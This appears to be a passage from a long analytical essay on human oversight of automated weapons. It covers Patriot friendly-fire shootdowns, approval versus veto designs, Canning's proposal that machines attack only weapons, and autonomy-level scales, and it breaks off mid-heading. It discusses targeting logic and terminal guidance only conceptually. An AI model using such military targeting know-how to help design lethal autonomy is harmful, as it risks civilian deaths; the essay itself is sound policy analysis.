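### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they ordered the batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode because nothing would fire until somebody brought a launcher to "ready".

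On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Electromagnetic interference probably caused the false track, perhaps because the Army had arranged its radars in an unusual way. At battalion headquarters the tactical director, the officer in charge of the engagement, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare. But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to come to ready fired by itself. The director either didn't know the batteries were in that mode or forgot it in the rush.

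Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its seeker to look for a ballistic missile and probably found a nearby US Navy F/A-18 instead. Hawley is confident of this explanation, but Scharre reports that Army investigators never established for certain why the missile targeted the jet. The pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

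This time a person really was on the loop and could still abort the shot after launch. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director for not doing so, because it judged that there had been enough evidence to abort. Hawley considers that unfair and a clear case of hindsight. He doubts that the launch crew knew for certain they had hit an F/A-18. As far as they could tell, they had shot at a ballistic missile and had no reason to abort.

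The standby rule was sensible in itself. It resembled the Aegis crew's key, except that the Aegis officer knew exactly what turning the key would do.

### What the inquiries found

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in that war. Nine were against real missiles and two (18%) were against friendly aircraft, a rate the Army found unacceptable. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked on to the jet.

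The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, identified Patriot's operating method as a cause that had little to do with any one crew. The method was "largely automatic", which suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq Patriot had only nine enemy missiles to shoot at, among some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft.

If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms over 41,000 flights, against nine true ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would be for friendly aircraft. In an attack by 300 missiles, the same four errors would be little more than 1% of the alarms. Firing by default is reckless in the first war but makes sense in the second, even though the software is equally accurate in both. The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, with changes to software, displays and training.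 It also recommended repairing the identification system, which had performed badly in many earlier exercises without anyone fixing it.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traced the failures to earlier problems, after a study requested by the general in charge of Army air defence. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers didn't fully correct this in later upgrades, and crew training never covered it. The Army's own board criticized that training for teaching "rote drills" instead of judgement, and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to so limited a standard. The Army made things worse by tending to put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley's team wanted operators to make the final firing decision and to be much more skilled.

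In *Patriot Wars*, ten years later, Hawley was more pessimistic about supervision itself. The general had described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching a screen on which almost nothing happens, and worse at intervening when something does, because by then they have lost track of the situation. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "de facto" fully automated. He had warned the Army of these problems in a 1992 paper, and a member of the investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

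The Army has since taught crews that the system can be wrong and shown them how to question its classifications. But as of 2017, training was not much longer than before, and similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, forbade them to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This moved the decision to people outside the battery. Hawley thinks the rule is often impractical against ballistic missiles because there may be no time to ask. The rule did no harm in 2003 only because Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles.

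The Navy's experience partly answers his pessimism. *Army of None* credits Aegis crews with nearly thirty years without another disaster like that of the Vincennes, the cruiser that shot down an airliner in 1988. Only the captain can activate the automatic rules or delegate that power in writing, and the captain in the simulation had 18 years of experience when he took command of his ship. Crews also use the system every day, while Patriot crews mostly wait. But the good record came from quiet years at sea, which were a weaker test than they seemed. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, though both crew members ejected and survived.

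### Approval and veto in experiments

The two Patriot incidents differed in too many other ways to show which design is better at catching errors. Laboratory studies can control for more of these differences. Engineers in this field call it "management by consent" when the machine needs approval to act and "management by exception" when it acts unless someone objects.

In a 2002 study in the journal *Presence*, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared management by consent, management by exception and manual control. Twelve people used all three to search for targets with one, two or four simulated drones. The computer's advice was always right for some participants and wrong 5% of the time for the others, and nobody told them which. Participants performed clearly better with management by consent than with either of the other two. The sample was very small, and searching for targets with drones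 is a calmer job than missile defence.

Requiring a person to approve each action can also fail when time is short. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents. Each descent contained a conflict, either because an instruction from air traffic control had incompatible goals or because the aircraft's computer was about to carry it out wrongly. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the computer go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss it when the computer did more than they had expected.

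Sharkey cites an experiment by Mary Cummings with an interface for directing Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Operators whose role was to approve the computer's choice became significantly less accurate when it recommended the wrong option. Sharkey rejects both this kind of approval and the veto, but he has an additional legal objection to the veto. Under the law of war, an attacker in doubt must presume in favour of civilians, whereas a weapon that fires unless someone objects will attack if its operator is in doubt and does not intervene.

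His objection is strong for a weapon aimed at people or buildings. It carries less weight when the target is an object approaching a warship at three times the speed of sound, which cannot be an airliner, though a slower object could be. The experiments favour requiring approval when the operator has time to think. They give no reason to expect that an officer with five seconds will catch many more errors when asked to approve an attack than when able to stop one. However, if the officer does nothing, a weapon that needs approval holds its fire, while one that acts unless stopped attacks.

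### When the link is gone

A supervisor also loses the veto if the command to stop can't reach the weapon. This is rarely a worry with a ship's gun. As Scharre points out, today's supervised weapons sit on ships, bases and vehicles with people on board, who control them through cables and can physically disable them. But a drone depends on radio, which the enemy will try to jam.

Designers have to decide in advance what a drone does when it loses contact. Scharre distinguishes three rules. A "fail-safe" drone attacks only targets that a person has already authorized. A "fail-dangerous" drone may also use limited force to defend itself. A "fail-deadly" drone keeps choosing new targets, so an enemy can turn a weapon with a human on the loop into one with a human out of the loop by jamming it.

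No one supervises Harpy, the Israeli radar-hunting drone, after launch. Before launch, its crew programs a search area and the kind of radar signal to attack. *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (Saxon, 2016) describes the last human decision as the decision to launch, not a judgement about a target. The manufacturer told Saxon in 2015 that a man is always in the loop when its systems acquire targets, and that no current system had the loitering mode. But its promotional material described a Harpy that loiters for hours, "detecting and attacking emitting targets". That description fits what others report about the weapon.

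Scharre compares Harpy with HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. HARM flies for about four and a half minutes, so a pilot has to fire it at a known or likely radar and can consider that particular radar, including whether it stands in the middle of a town. Harpy can stay up for more than two and a half hours, and its crew can only judge whether attacking radars in the area is acceptable in general. If both weapons had the same faulty software, Harpy would have far more chances to find a wrong target. Each weapon could still destroy only one target, but a reusable drone with several missiles and the same fault could hit one wrong target after another.

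The war in Ukraine has made a more limited form of autonomy common. Small attack drones often lose their video link in the last few hundred metres, because jammers are close to the target or the drone has dropped behind trees. With terminal guidance, the operator marks a vehicle on the screen before the link is lost. Software then follows that patch of the image and steers the drone into it without further contact with the operator.

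A person has chosen the target here, as with a homing missile, but for a few seconds the operator cannot call off the attack if an ambulance pulls up alongside or the software switches to another vehicle. Operators have much less control over the Russian V2U, which according to Ukrainian intelligence finds its own targets, because it may attack a target that no operator has seen.

Public figures on the benefits are rough. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Her estimate does not cover what the remaining drones hit. The company Auterion announced in July 2025 that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits, but that figure counts orders rather than drones flown, and Ukraine uses drones by the million. Both figures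 are more than a year old, and equipment in this war changes within months.

### Whether the launch decision is enough

Some military writers conclude that armed forces should stop worrying about the veto and put their effort into earlier decisions. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional education, makes this case and proposes replacing "out of the loop" with "human starts the loop". It argues that in a fast engagement, a person can't approve an attack in time to protect the unit or veto one in time to stop a mistake. Yet no weapon acts without human input, because people design it, set the conditions under which it attacks, choose where to use it and switch it on. According to the article, Phalanx, Patriot, Harpy and the Auto-Special mode of Aegis already work this way, as does an American sea mine from 1979 that fires a torpedo at passing submarines.

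Writing from a naval officer's point of view, Montgomery (2019) argues in *Trust in the Machine* that US policy rests on outdated assumptions about how much time people have and on too much faith in their judgement. The paper opens with a fictional attack on a destroyer in the South China Sea. The crew has set Aegis to require permission before firing, as is usual in peacetime, and the missiles arrive before anyone gives it.

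Aegis also provides the best evidence for keeping a human on the loop. Its captain approves the rules for a particular sea and enemy, the crew tests them there, and the captain activates them when an attack seems likely. The machine then carries out decisions that an experienced officer had time to think through.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had started the loop too, by switching on their battery, but they had not written the criteria that classified a descending aircraft as a missile. *Army of None* contrasts Aegis, whose rules express the captain's intent, with the Patriot of 2003, whose rules expressed the intent of designers and testers who had done their work years before. A person can't bear much responsibility for a launch decision without knowing what the weapon will treat as a target.

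The Cove also applies the argument from speed to too many weapons. A ship has seconds to stop an incoming missile, but Harpy has no such deadline when it attacks a radar on the ground. The article accepts that a human must stay in the loop for operations like drone strikes, where operators have minutes or hours. Harpy has no communications link to an operator, but such a link is sometimes possible. Harpy's successor, the Harop, adds cameras and an option for human control. Scharre suggests that a crew in a nearby aircraft could approve targets over a short-range connection that resists jamming, and he thinks the need for fully autonomous attack in contested areas is unproven.

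The Cove fairly replies that some links will fail anyway and that the line between attack and defence is thin. If shooting down a bomber 100 miles away counts as defence, destroying it at its airfield arguably does too. But the airfield may have changed since the launch, and a commander who relies on the launch decision alone has no way to respond. Scharre also worries that identical weapons share identical faults, so a hundred copies of one program can make the same mistake at the same moment, which different officers rarely do. Even a supervisor who always acts too late to stop the first wrong attack can ground the rest of the fleet before the second.

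## Canning's rule that machines attack weapons and people decide about people

The approval and veto designs described so far apply to every shot, whatever the target. John Canning, a chief engineer at the US Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia, wanted the person's role to depend on the target. Under his rule, machines would attack enemy weapons by themselves, and a person would decide whether to attack people.

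### An operator "welded" to each machine

The idea grew out of legal advice. In September 2003 the centre invited lawyers from the Navy and the defense secretary's office to meet its engineers. The engineers wanted to know what it would take to build armed machines "that could decide for themselves when to pull the trigger" (Canning 2009, *You've just been disarmed. Have a nice day!*). They expected the law to be a major problem.

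Canning and Dabringer (2010), in *Ethical Challenges of Unmanned Systems*, report that Navy lawyers would require a person in the loop to identify targets and control the weapons of any armed machine meant to target people. The lawyers thought a person in the loop might not be needed if the machine was meant to target only the "bow" or the "arrow", never the "archer".

Canning also surveyed the political obstacles in a 2005 report for the Navy. Grey Havoc quotes its introduction in an internet forum post, *A definitive work on factors impacting the arming of unmanned vehicles*. According to the introduction, Americans expect few casualties on their own side, which favours sending machines, but policymakers feared armed machines "going out of control" and causing unintended deaths. That reluctance had eased somewhat after the armed Predator drone's success in Afghanistan and Yemen.

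Canning objected mainly to the cost of requiring a person in the "weapons release" loop. In his 2006 briefing slides, *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, he wrote that this requirement effectively "welded" an operator to each armed machine. He called this a "performance- and cost-killer" for any force that wanted large numbers of them. Personnel is typically the largest cost over a system's lifetime.

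### The rule on the 2006 slides

Canning proposed to "let the machines target other machines" and "let men target men". The "other machines" are enemy weapons of all kinds, which armed unmanned systems would automatically identify and disable or destroy. An operator could take remote control when a force had to attack a person, for instance to disable the enemy's command structure.

He set this out in two tables, one for what the law allows and one for what his machines would do. The table below combines them.

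| People at the scene | Things at the scene | What the law allows a force to target | What Canning's machine may target by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful targets | Lawful targets | Both | The things only |
| Protected | Lawful targets | The things | The things |
| Lawful targets | Protected | The people | Nothing |
| Protected | Protected | Nothing | Nothing |

The rule is stricter than the law only in the first and third rows, where the people are lawful targets, so it directly protects enemy fighters. Civilians near a missile launcher are in the second row, where the machine may target the same things as a soldier. The rule protects them indirectly, because a machine that never selects people as targets can't mistake a shopkeeper for a fighter, though it can still mistake the shopkeeper's ladder for a rocket launcher.

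Before destroying a weapon, the machine would warn the enemy using it and give him a chance to abandon it. In his slides, Canning suggested delivering the warning by long-range loudspeaker. If the enemy ignored the warning, the machine could drive him away from the weapon with a non-lethal device such as Active Denial, a beam that heats the skin painfully. Canning wrote that an enemy could abandon his weapon and survive, or keep using it and die.

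Canning described a control called "Dial-a-Level" that would switch the machine between attacking weapons automatically and attacking people under remote control. He did not specify who would turn the dial, or what the machine should do if a person stepped in front of the weapon it was attacking.

Canning also wanted every machine to record what its sensors detected before and during an engagement, as American police cars record traffic stops. He worried about spoofing, where an enemy tricks a machine into killing people it should have spared. Such killings could end political support almost at once, and a recording would provide "direct evidence of enemy guilt". It would also show the machine's own mistakes. In *Building a Better WarBot*, Sparrow (2008) wants such records so that investigators can work out who was responsible whenever something goes wrong.

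Canning's slide on protecting the machines is hard to reconcile with the rule. He expected them to draw fire, and one possible defence he listed was to "kill the source", on the grounds that the enemy had already shown hostile intent. If the source is a man with a rifle, it is unclear whether the machine should aim at the rifle or the man.

### Where the asking came from

Canning's slides provide only for human operators who can control the machine remotely. Some later descriptions add that the machine asks permission before it attacks a person, but the slides do not include that step.

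The earliest known version of the rule in which the machine asks permission is in a news story, The Register's *New Laws of Robotics proposed for US kill-bots* (2007). Its sub-headline used the phrase "machines to ask before snuffing humans", and the story attributed to Canning the view that a machine should seek an operator's permission if it needs to target humans. Murph repeated this on the technology site Engadget in *Guidelines for autonomous killbots proposed*, crediting The Register. Three years later, Canning and Dabringer were still writing about a "man-in-the-loop" for machines that target people, not about a machine that asks. The ask-first wording therefore seems to be a journalist's paraphrase.

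Under remote control, an operator is already watching through the machine's cameras and picks out the person to attack. In an ask-first design, the machine finds the person, stops and sends a request to an operator who may have been busy with another machine a moment earlier. That operator has to understand the scene quickly from whatever the machine sends.

Ask-first also differs from having a human in the loop, where the operator approves every attack. An ask-first weapon can destroy an unattended rocket launcher without approval, but it needs the operator's approval before attacking a soldier walking towards the launcher. People's safety depends on how the machine classifies its targets. If it classifies a man on a motorcycle as a military vehicle, it can attack without sending a request, and the operator never learns that a decision was needed.

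An ask-first design could solve Canning's cost problem, but only in some wars. Suppose a force has 40 armed machines, and an operator needs five minutes to decide about each possible human target. If each machine meets one such target every four hours, the fleet sends 10 requests an hour, which one operator can just about handle. If each machine meets one every 15 minutes, as it might in a town where many men carry guns, the fleet sends 160 requests an hour and needs at least 14 operators. That is still fewer than one operator per machine, but requests tend to arrive in bunches when fighting starts. A force with too few operators for these peaks will have long queues or hasty decisions.

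### From destroying weapons to disarming people

By 2009 Canning was focusing more on how a machine could disarm an enemy without killing him. He liked to describe a "dream machine" that walks up to an enemy soldier, takes his rifle and saws it in half with a diamond-tipped blade. It then hands back the two pieces and tells him to have a nice day.

Canning and Dabringer distinguish weapons that a person carries from weapons that a person rides. A soldier carries a rifle or pistol, so the machine might use a non-lethal device to separate him from it. When a crew rides in a tank or warship, it may be enough to put a hole through the tank's gun barrel or wreck the ship's steering, without blowing up the tank or sinking the ship. Canning and Dabringer write that if some of the crew die anyway, limited harm to them may be acceptable because they were lawful targets.

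The 2006 version relied on the enemy choosing to drop his weapon, while the later one relies more on the machine using so little force that its mistakes do little harm. This is a better idea, although the dream machine was as much a joke as a design. A robot that walks up to an armed man to take his rifle has to survive being shot at from a metre away, and the man can run. Putting a hole through a tank's gun barrel is more practical, but an armed force that expects to be shot at in the meantime will usually prefer to destroy the tank.

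### One rifle and three people

Suppose a machine on patrol detects a Kalashnikov rifle. The person carrying it may be a fighter on his way to an ambush, a herdsman guarding his goats, or a child bringing an uncle's rifle home. The fighter and his rifle are lawful targets. The herdsman and the child are civilians, and their rifles are civilian objects because they contribute nothing to the enemy's military action. The table shows what happens under different versions of Canning's rule, with an unattended mortar for comparison.

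| What the machine finds | A machine that may shoot at the rifle after a warning | An ask-first machine | Canning's dream machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter with a rifle | Fires if he keeps it; he probably dies | Asks; the operator may approve | He loses his rifle |
| Herdsman with a rifle | Fires if he keeps it; he probably dies | Asks; the operator should refuse | He loses his rifle |
| Child with a rifle | Fires if the child keeps it; the child probably dies | Asks; the operator should refuse | The child loses the rifle |
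| Enemy mortar with nobody near it | Destroys it | Destroys it without asking | Destroys it |

A machine that looks only for weapons treats the herdsman, the child and the fighter the same. The warning doesn't help much to tell them apart, because it shows who obeys, not who is a fighter. The herdsman may not know the language, or may keep hold of a rifle that he can't afford to replace. The child may run while still holding the weapon. The fighter, who has the most reason to expect such a machine, may know to drop the rifle and fetch another later.

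The ask-first machine at least passes the question to an operator who may be able to answer it. But the operator needs more information than the fact that the man has a rifle. It would help to see a herd of goats on the screen, or to know that men in this valley usually carry guns. From a still picture of a man with a gun, the operator can tell little more than the machine could.

### Recognising a weapon is only half the job

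Canning knew that identifying targets was the central difficulty. On one of his slides, he asks how to distinguish a cruise ship from a warship, and people who are "just mad at you" from a determined enemy. Attacking weapons rather than people was supposed to avoid the second problem, because a machine can detect rifles without assessing their owners' intentions.

Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, objected to Canning's proposal by name. He wrote that it will often be difficult to distinguish a hostile insurgent from a tribesman who carries an AK-47 because that is the local custom. A machine could also kill far too many civilians by attacking a mortar that is firing at the machine's own side from a hospital car park. A force that refused to take these risks could use such machines only in a limited range of places.

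Sparrow (2016) later extended the argument to larger weapons in *Robots and respect*. He points out that old tanks stand in playgrounds for children to climb on and that neutral warships pass through a warring country's waters. A machine can correctly identify these as tanks or warships and still be wrong to attack them. A warship is also no longer a lawful target once its guns are destroyed and its crew is struggling to keep it afloat, but its radar signature may not have changed.

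These examples hold up better than his doubts about machine vision. He thought a machine would struggle to tell an assault rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella. Image recognition has improved greatly since 2016, and current AI models can also draw conclusions from the rest of a scene, which Sparrow expected to require human-level intelligence. A good model might now detect the goats or the playground swings. But sometimes nothing in view explains why a man is carrying a rifle, and then better vision doesn't help. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, argued in its 2019 policy note *Targeting people* that detecting a firearm, even in combination with data on clothing, gestures, height and location, would not make its holder a valid target.

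In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist who campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, discusses Harpy, a weapon that attacks radars. Harpy uses a database to rule out friendly radars but can't tell whether a radar stands at an anti-aircraft site or on the roof of a school. Sharkey doesn't mention Canning, but Harpy fits Canning's rule well because it targets equipment and takes no account of people, including any children in the school.

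A machine that attacks only weapons still has to detect the people nearby, identify which of them are civilians, and apply the rule of proportionality. Sharkey divides this last task into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the bomb that kills the fewest bystanders, which software can already help with. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all, and he thinks that decision belongs to an accountable commander.

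Canning's argument against a rival proposal also applies to his machine. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had proposed letting robots target enemy combatants by themselves, with an "ethical governor", software that would apply the rules for using force and prevent unlawful attacks. Canning and Dabringer replied that nobody delivers software this complex without errors, and that nobody can be sure of having found the last one. A program that identifies weapons and checks for bystanders would also be very complex. Canning can fairly answer, but only for unattended weapons, that nobody dies if his machine mistakes one abandoned truck for another, whereas errors in Arkin's machine could kill people directly.

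### Whether the holder's death is incidental

Most weapons in use have somebody holding them or sitting inside them. One slide quotes an Air Force lawyer, Major Craig Burton, who said that a force could often target the gunman, the gun or both, and "legally there's no difference". The Register argued that this left a loophole in Canning's rule, because a robot could decide for itself to destroy an AK-47 and kill the man holding it, whose death would count as collateral damage.

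Calling the death collateral changes little in law. If the man is an enemy fighter, the force may attack him directly, as Burton says, so it need not describe his death as a side effect. If he is a civilian who takes no part in the fighting, his rifle is normally not a military objective, and the force may not attack it. Even if it were one, the gain from destroying a single rifle would hardly justify killing a civilian.

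Navy lawyers wanted a person to control any machine that targeted people. A machine that fires a bullet at a rifle pressed against a man's shoulder has effectively attacked the man, but its owners could say that nobody needed to approve the shot because it was aimed at the rifle. An ask-first rule can close this gap if it requires the machine to ask whenever an attack is likely to kill or injure somebody, not only when it aims at a person.

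That would bring back many of the operators Canning wanted to remove, because tanks, bombers and submarines normally have people in them. His rule counts all of these as weapons, so a homing torpedo could sink a submarine and kill everyone aboard without a person having to decide whether to attack them.

One can defend treating the submarine differently from the rifle on the grounds that the people in an enemy submarine are almost all lawful targets, while a man with a rifle may be a herdsman. This defence depends on how reliably one can tell from the object who is inside or nearby, and has little to do with whether the machine aims at a person or a thing.

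### The precedents

Canning's most practical argument was that armed forces already had weapons like this, and his slides list five. Three, Aegis, Phalanx and Patriot, are the air and missile defences described earlier, in their automatic modes. The other two are the US Navy's Tomahawk anti-ship missile, in service from 1983 until about 1992, and the CAPTOR mine, in service from 1979 to 2000. The Navy fired the Tomahawk towards an area where it expected an enemy ship, and the missile then flew a winding course, listening for the ship's radar and searching with its own. The CAPTOR lay on the sea floor, ignored surface ships, and released a torpedo when it heard a submarine.

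Canning wrote that each of these systems targets the bow or the arrow, though people may die "as a secondary consequence". He took them as proof that the law already accepted automatic attacks on weapons. The Navy's legal handbook, which he quotes, allows missiles that find their targets beyond the horizon, but requires that their sensors, or targeting data from elsewhere, be good enough to discriminate effectively between targets.

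The list does show that automatic attack on objects isn't unlawful in itself. Sparrow reached a similar conclusion in 2016, though he favoured a ban on other grounds. He thought autonomous weapons might reliably distinguish military from civilian targets in anti-submarine warfare, air-to-air combat, and attacks on artillery or air defences. Some of these settings contain few civilians, and tanks and guns look different from cars and lorries, both by eye and on radar. Commanders could lower the risk further by confining a weapon to a defined area.

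The five precedents are much weaker evidence for robots that collect rifles in a town, because they all attack large or fast military objects that civilians rarely own. Patriot is also an odd choice for a proposal meant to spare people. Its two shootdowns in 2003, three years before the briefing, had shown that a system looking for missiles can kill people.

Canning also pointed out that many countries have banned anti-personnel mines while anti-tank mines remain legal, which he took to show the difference between targeting people and targeting things. In the 2006 slides, the essential problem with anti-personnel mines was that they stay lethal for decades after a war, but in the 2010 chapter it was that they can't distinguish a soldier from a child. Anti-tank mines have similar faults, since they last just as long and a loaded bus can set off one that reacts to weight. A rule that separates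 people from objects reduces the number of people who can trigger a weapon by walking past, but it doesn't ensure that the objects are military.

### When the machine cannot wait for an answer

The ask-first design assumes that the machine has time to ask permission and a communications link to ask over. The Register doubted this for air defence, where time is short and it is hard to tell a crewed jet from a missile on radar. Canning's rule avoids the delay by treating a crewed jet as a weapon that the machine can attack without permission, but this gives up the pilot's protection.

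On the ground, an unmanned machine has an advantage over a soldier because, as Canning and Dabringer write, "robots have no life to lose". A robot facing a man with a rifle can hold its fire until an operator answers, and only the robot is at risk. If the enemy jams the link, it can go on attacking unattended weapons and leave people alone. This is probably the strongest case for ask-first, but it fails when soldiers depend on the robot for protection, because they may die while the robot waits. It also requires an armed force to accept losing expensive machines, and the slide about killing the source of incoming fire suggests that Canning had doubts about that.

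Sparrow raises two objections to weapons that "phone home" for instructions. One is that a weapon that has to ask loses the main military advantages of autonomy, which are speed and the ability to work without a communications link. This is only partly true of ask-first designs, because the machine keeps both advantages when it attacks objects.

His other objection is to machines that ask whenever they meet a moral question they can't resolve. He argues that a machine that can't make moral judgements can't be trusted to notice when a judgement is difficult. Ask-first largely avoids this problem because the machine asks about a class of target, so it has to recognise that a human being is there, which is much easier than recognising a dilemma. But it still decides alone whether to attack the mortar in the hospital car park, unless its designers have also programmed it to ask about weapons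 near hospitals.

### Later rules that separate people from objects

The Pentagon's first directive on autonomy in weapons, issued in November 2012, drew a similar line under much tighter conditions. It let commanders use human-supervised autonomous weapons to select and engage targets, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets", but only for local defence against attacks that were urgent or came in overwhelming numbers. The weapon had to be defending either a fixed installation with people in it or the crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle that carried it. The directive separately allowed autonomous weapons to use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of electronic jamming, against materiel targets, meaning military objects rather than people.

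Canning's roaming weapon-destroyers would not have qualified for the exemption from senior review, because they search for targets and work without supervision. The directive required senior officials to approve such weapons, and weapons that select people, before development and again before fielding, but it banned neither. The 2023 version is similar, but uses the term "materiel targets" where the old one excluded humans. It also extends the exemption to supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles.

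In its 2019 note, Article 36 quoted the International Committee of the Red Cross as suggesting that ethical concerns might "perhaps" rule out autonomous weapons for use against people. In May 2021 the Committee recommended that states prohibit such weapons. It would allow other autonomous weapons within limits, such as attacking only objects that are military by nature and operating only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. The second limit would rule out an autonomous attack on Sharkey's radar on the school roof, which Canning's rule left to the machine. A person could still attack people with a remotely controlled weapon, as Canning also intended, because the Committee doesn't define such a weapon as autonomous.

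Article 36 also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and part of its case would hold even if the weapons made no mistakes. It argues that software which matches people to a profile treats them as objects, and that nobody weighs the reasons for killing a particular person. It also objects to measures that adapt the world to the machine, such as clearing civilians from an area so that the weapons can operate there. Anyone who stays may then have to prove that they are not a target, which reverses the law's presumption in favour of civilians. Canning's loudspeaker creates the same problem for the herdsman, who loses his protection if he does not put down his rifle.

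Some governments and armed forces would ban only the targeting of people. Article 36 cites an October 2019 German army paper suggesting that a ban on lethal anti-personnel systems would be enough, leaving out weapons meant mainly for use against objects such as tanks, ships and aircraft. Article 36 considers this too narrow because many of its objections to targeting people also apply to attacks on objects, although it accepts that some of these attacks may be justifiable in limited circumstances that states have yet to define. The Red Cross supports regulating both because weapons aimed at objects can also kill the people inside or near them.

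## Levels of autonomy in the defence roadmaps

Canning's "Dial-a-Level" had only two settings. Engineers in other fields had used longer scales since the 1970s, ranging from a person doing everything to a machine doing everything. American defence planners adopted such scales in their roadmaps, a series of public documents on how the Pentagon expected drones, ground robots and unmanned boats to develop over the following 25 years. On such a scale, each step up looks like progress, and human control can look like something that better technology will make unnecessary.

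### Ten levels for an underwater robot

The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a 1978 report by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Sound signals travel slowly through water and carry little information, so a person on the surface can't easily steer every movement of a robot arm on the sea floor. Sheridan and Verplank wanted the robot's computer to do some of the work, and listed ten ways to divide a decision between the person and the computer. The last column of the table applies their list to attacks.

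| Level | How the person and computer divide the work | If the action is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides everything and leaves the computer only the execution | Human in the loop |
| 2 | The computer works out the options | Human in the loop |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one | Human in the loop |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out | Human in the loop |
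| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Human in the loop |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it | Human on the loop |
| 7 | The computer acts, then tells the person | Human out of the loop |
| 8 | The computer acts and tells the person only if asked | Human out of the loop |
| 9 | The computer acts and decides what to tell the person | Human out of the loop |
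| 10 | The computer decides whether to act at all, and whether to tell the person | Human out of the loop |

Five of the ten levels put a human in the loop, but the person's job varies widely among them. At level 2, an officer has to compare a list of possible targets, whereas at level 5 the officer only decides whether to approve a single target.

Levels 7 to 10 differ mainly in what people learn about the machine's actions. A commander who hears about every attack can ground a faulty weapon after its first mistake. If the weapon reports only what its software classifies as important, the commander may not learn of the mistake until someone counts the casualties.

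Level 6 of the 1978 scale gave the person "plenty of time" to stop the computer. When Sheridan and two colleagues restated the scale in 2000, they changed this to a "restricted time to veto", which better describes a missile-defence crew with 22 seconds to decide.

### A different level for each stage

In their 2000 paper *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens pointed out that the ten levels mostly describe how a person and a computer choose an action, which is only part of a task. They divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A designer can set a different level of automation for each stage.

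The Patriot air defence system is at level 5 on the ten-level scale in semi-automatic mode and at level 6 in automatic mode. As the table shows, little changes between the two modes.

| Stage | Patriot in semi-automatic mode | Patriot in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The radar finds and tracks objects | The same |
| Analysing it | The computer classifies each object | The same |
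| Deciding | An operator authorizes the shot | The computer fires unless an operator stops it |
| Acting | The interceptor steers itself to the target | The same |

The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado was in semi-automatic mode, the lower autonomy setting. Its computer made the decisive mistake at the second stage, when it classified the aircraft as a missile. Treating Patriot's autonomy as a single scale would therefore lead to recommending a setting the crew was already using.

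Parasuraman and his colleagues also proposed a method for choosing the levels. The designer picks a provisional level for each stage and asks how it will affect the person's workload, awareness of the situation, vigilance and skills. The designer then considers how reliable the machine is and the consequences of a wrong decision. They were more willing to automate the gathering and analysis of information than decisions where a mistake could be disastrous. Patriot shows a limit to that advice, because a person relying on a wrong analysis can easily make a disastrous decision.

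### The four levels of the 2011 roadmap

The Department of Defense's roadmap for 2011–2036 used a four-level scale, which it described as the most often cited. The table summarizes each level and matches it with the nearest type of control over an attack.

| Level | How the system works | Nearest type of control over an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human operated | A person makes all the decisions, though the system may report what it senses | In the loop |
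| 2. Human delegated | The vehicle performs functions such as engine control by itself once a person turns them on | In the loop, unless firing is one of those functions |
| 3. Human supervised | With broad permission from a person, the system does many things by itself; either of them can start an action within the current task | On the loop, unless each shot needs approval |
| 4. Fully autonomous | A person sets goals, and the system turns them into tasks and performs them alone | Out of the loop, unless a person can step in in time |

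The exceptions in the last column are common. For example, a drone might fly its own route and land by itself but need a pilot to authorize every missile, which puts its flying at level 3 or 4 and its shooting at level 1. A navy could call this drone "human supervised" and a critic could call it "fully autonomous", but neither term shows that a human is in the loop for every attack.

Phalanx, the automatic gun on US warships, is even harder to assign to one level. The crew switches its automatic mode on and off, which suggests level 2. They watch the gun and can order it to hold fire, which suggests level 3. But it also finds and shoots at missiles without further help, as a level 4 system would.

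The fit is poor because the planners were describing vehicles rather than attacks. Their definitions mention engine controls but not weapons. They also don't specify how long a supervisor has to stop an action, which largely determines whether a veto is useful. Even at the "fully autonomous" level, a person can "enter the loop" in an emergency, although the planners expected this might involve long delays.

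The planners presented the levels as stages to advance through. The table appears under the heading "Transcending to Higher Levels of Autonomy", after a list of autonomy's benefits.

### Sliding autonomy

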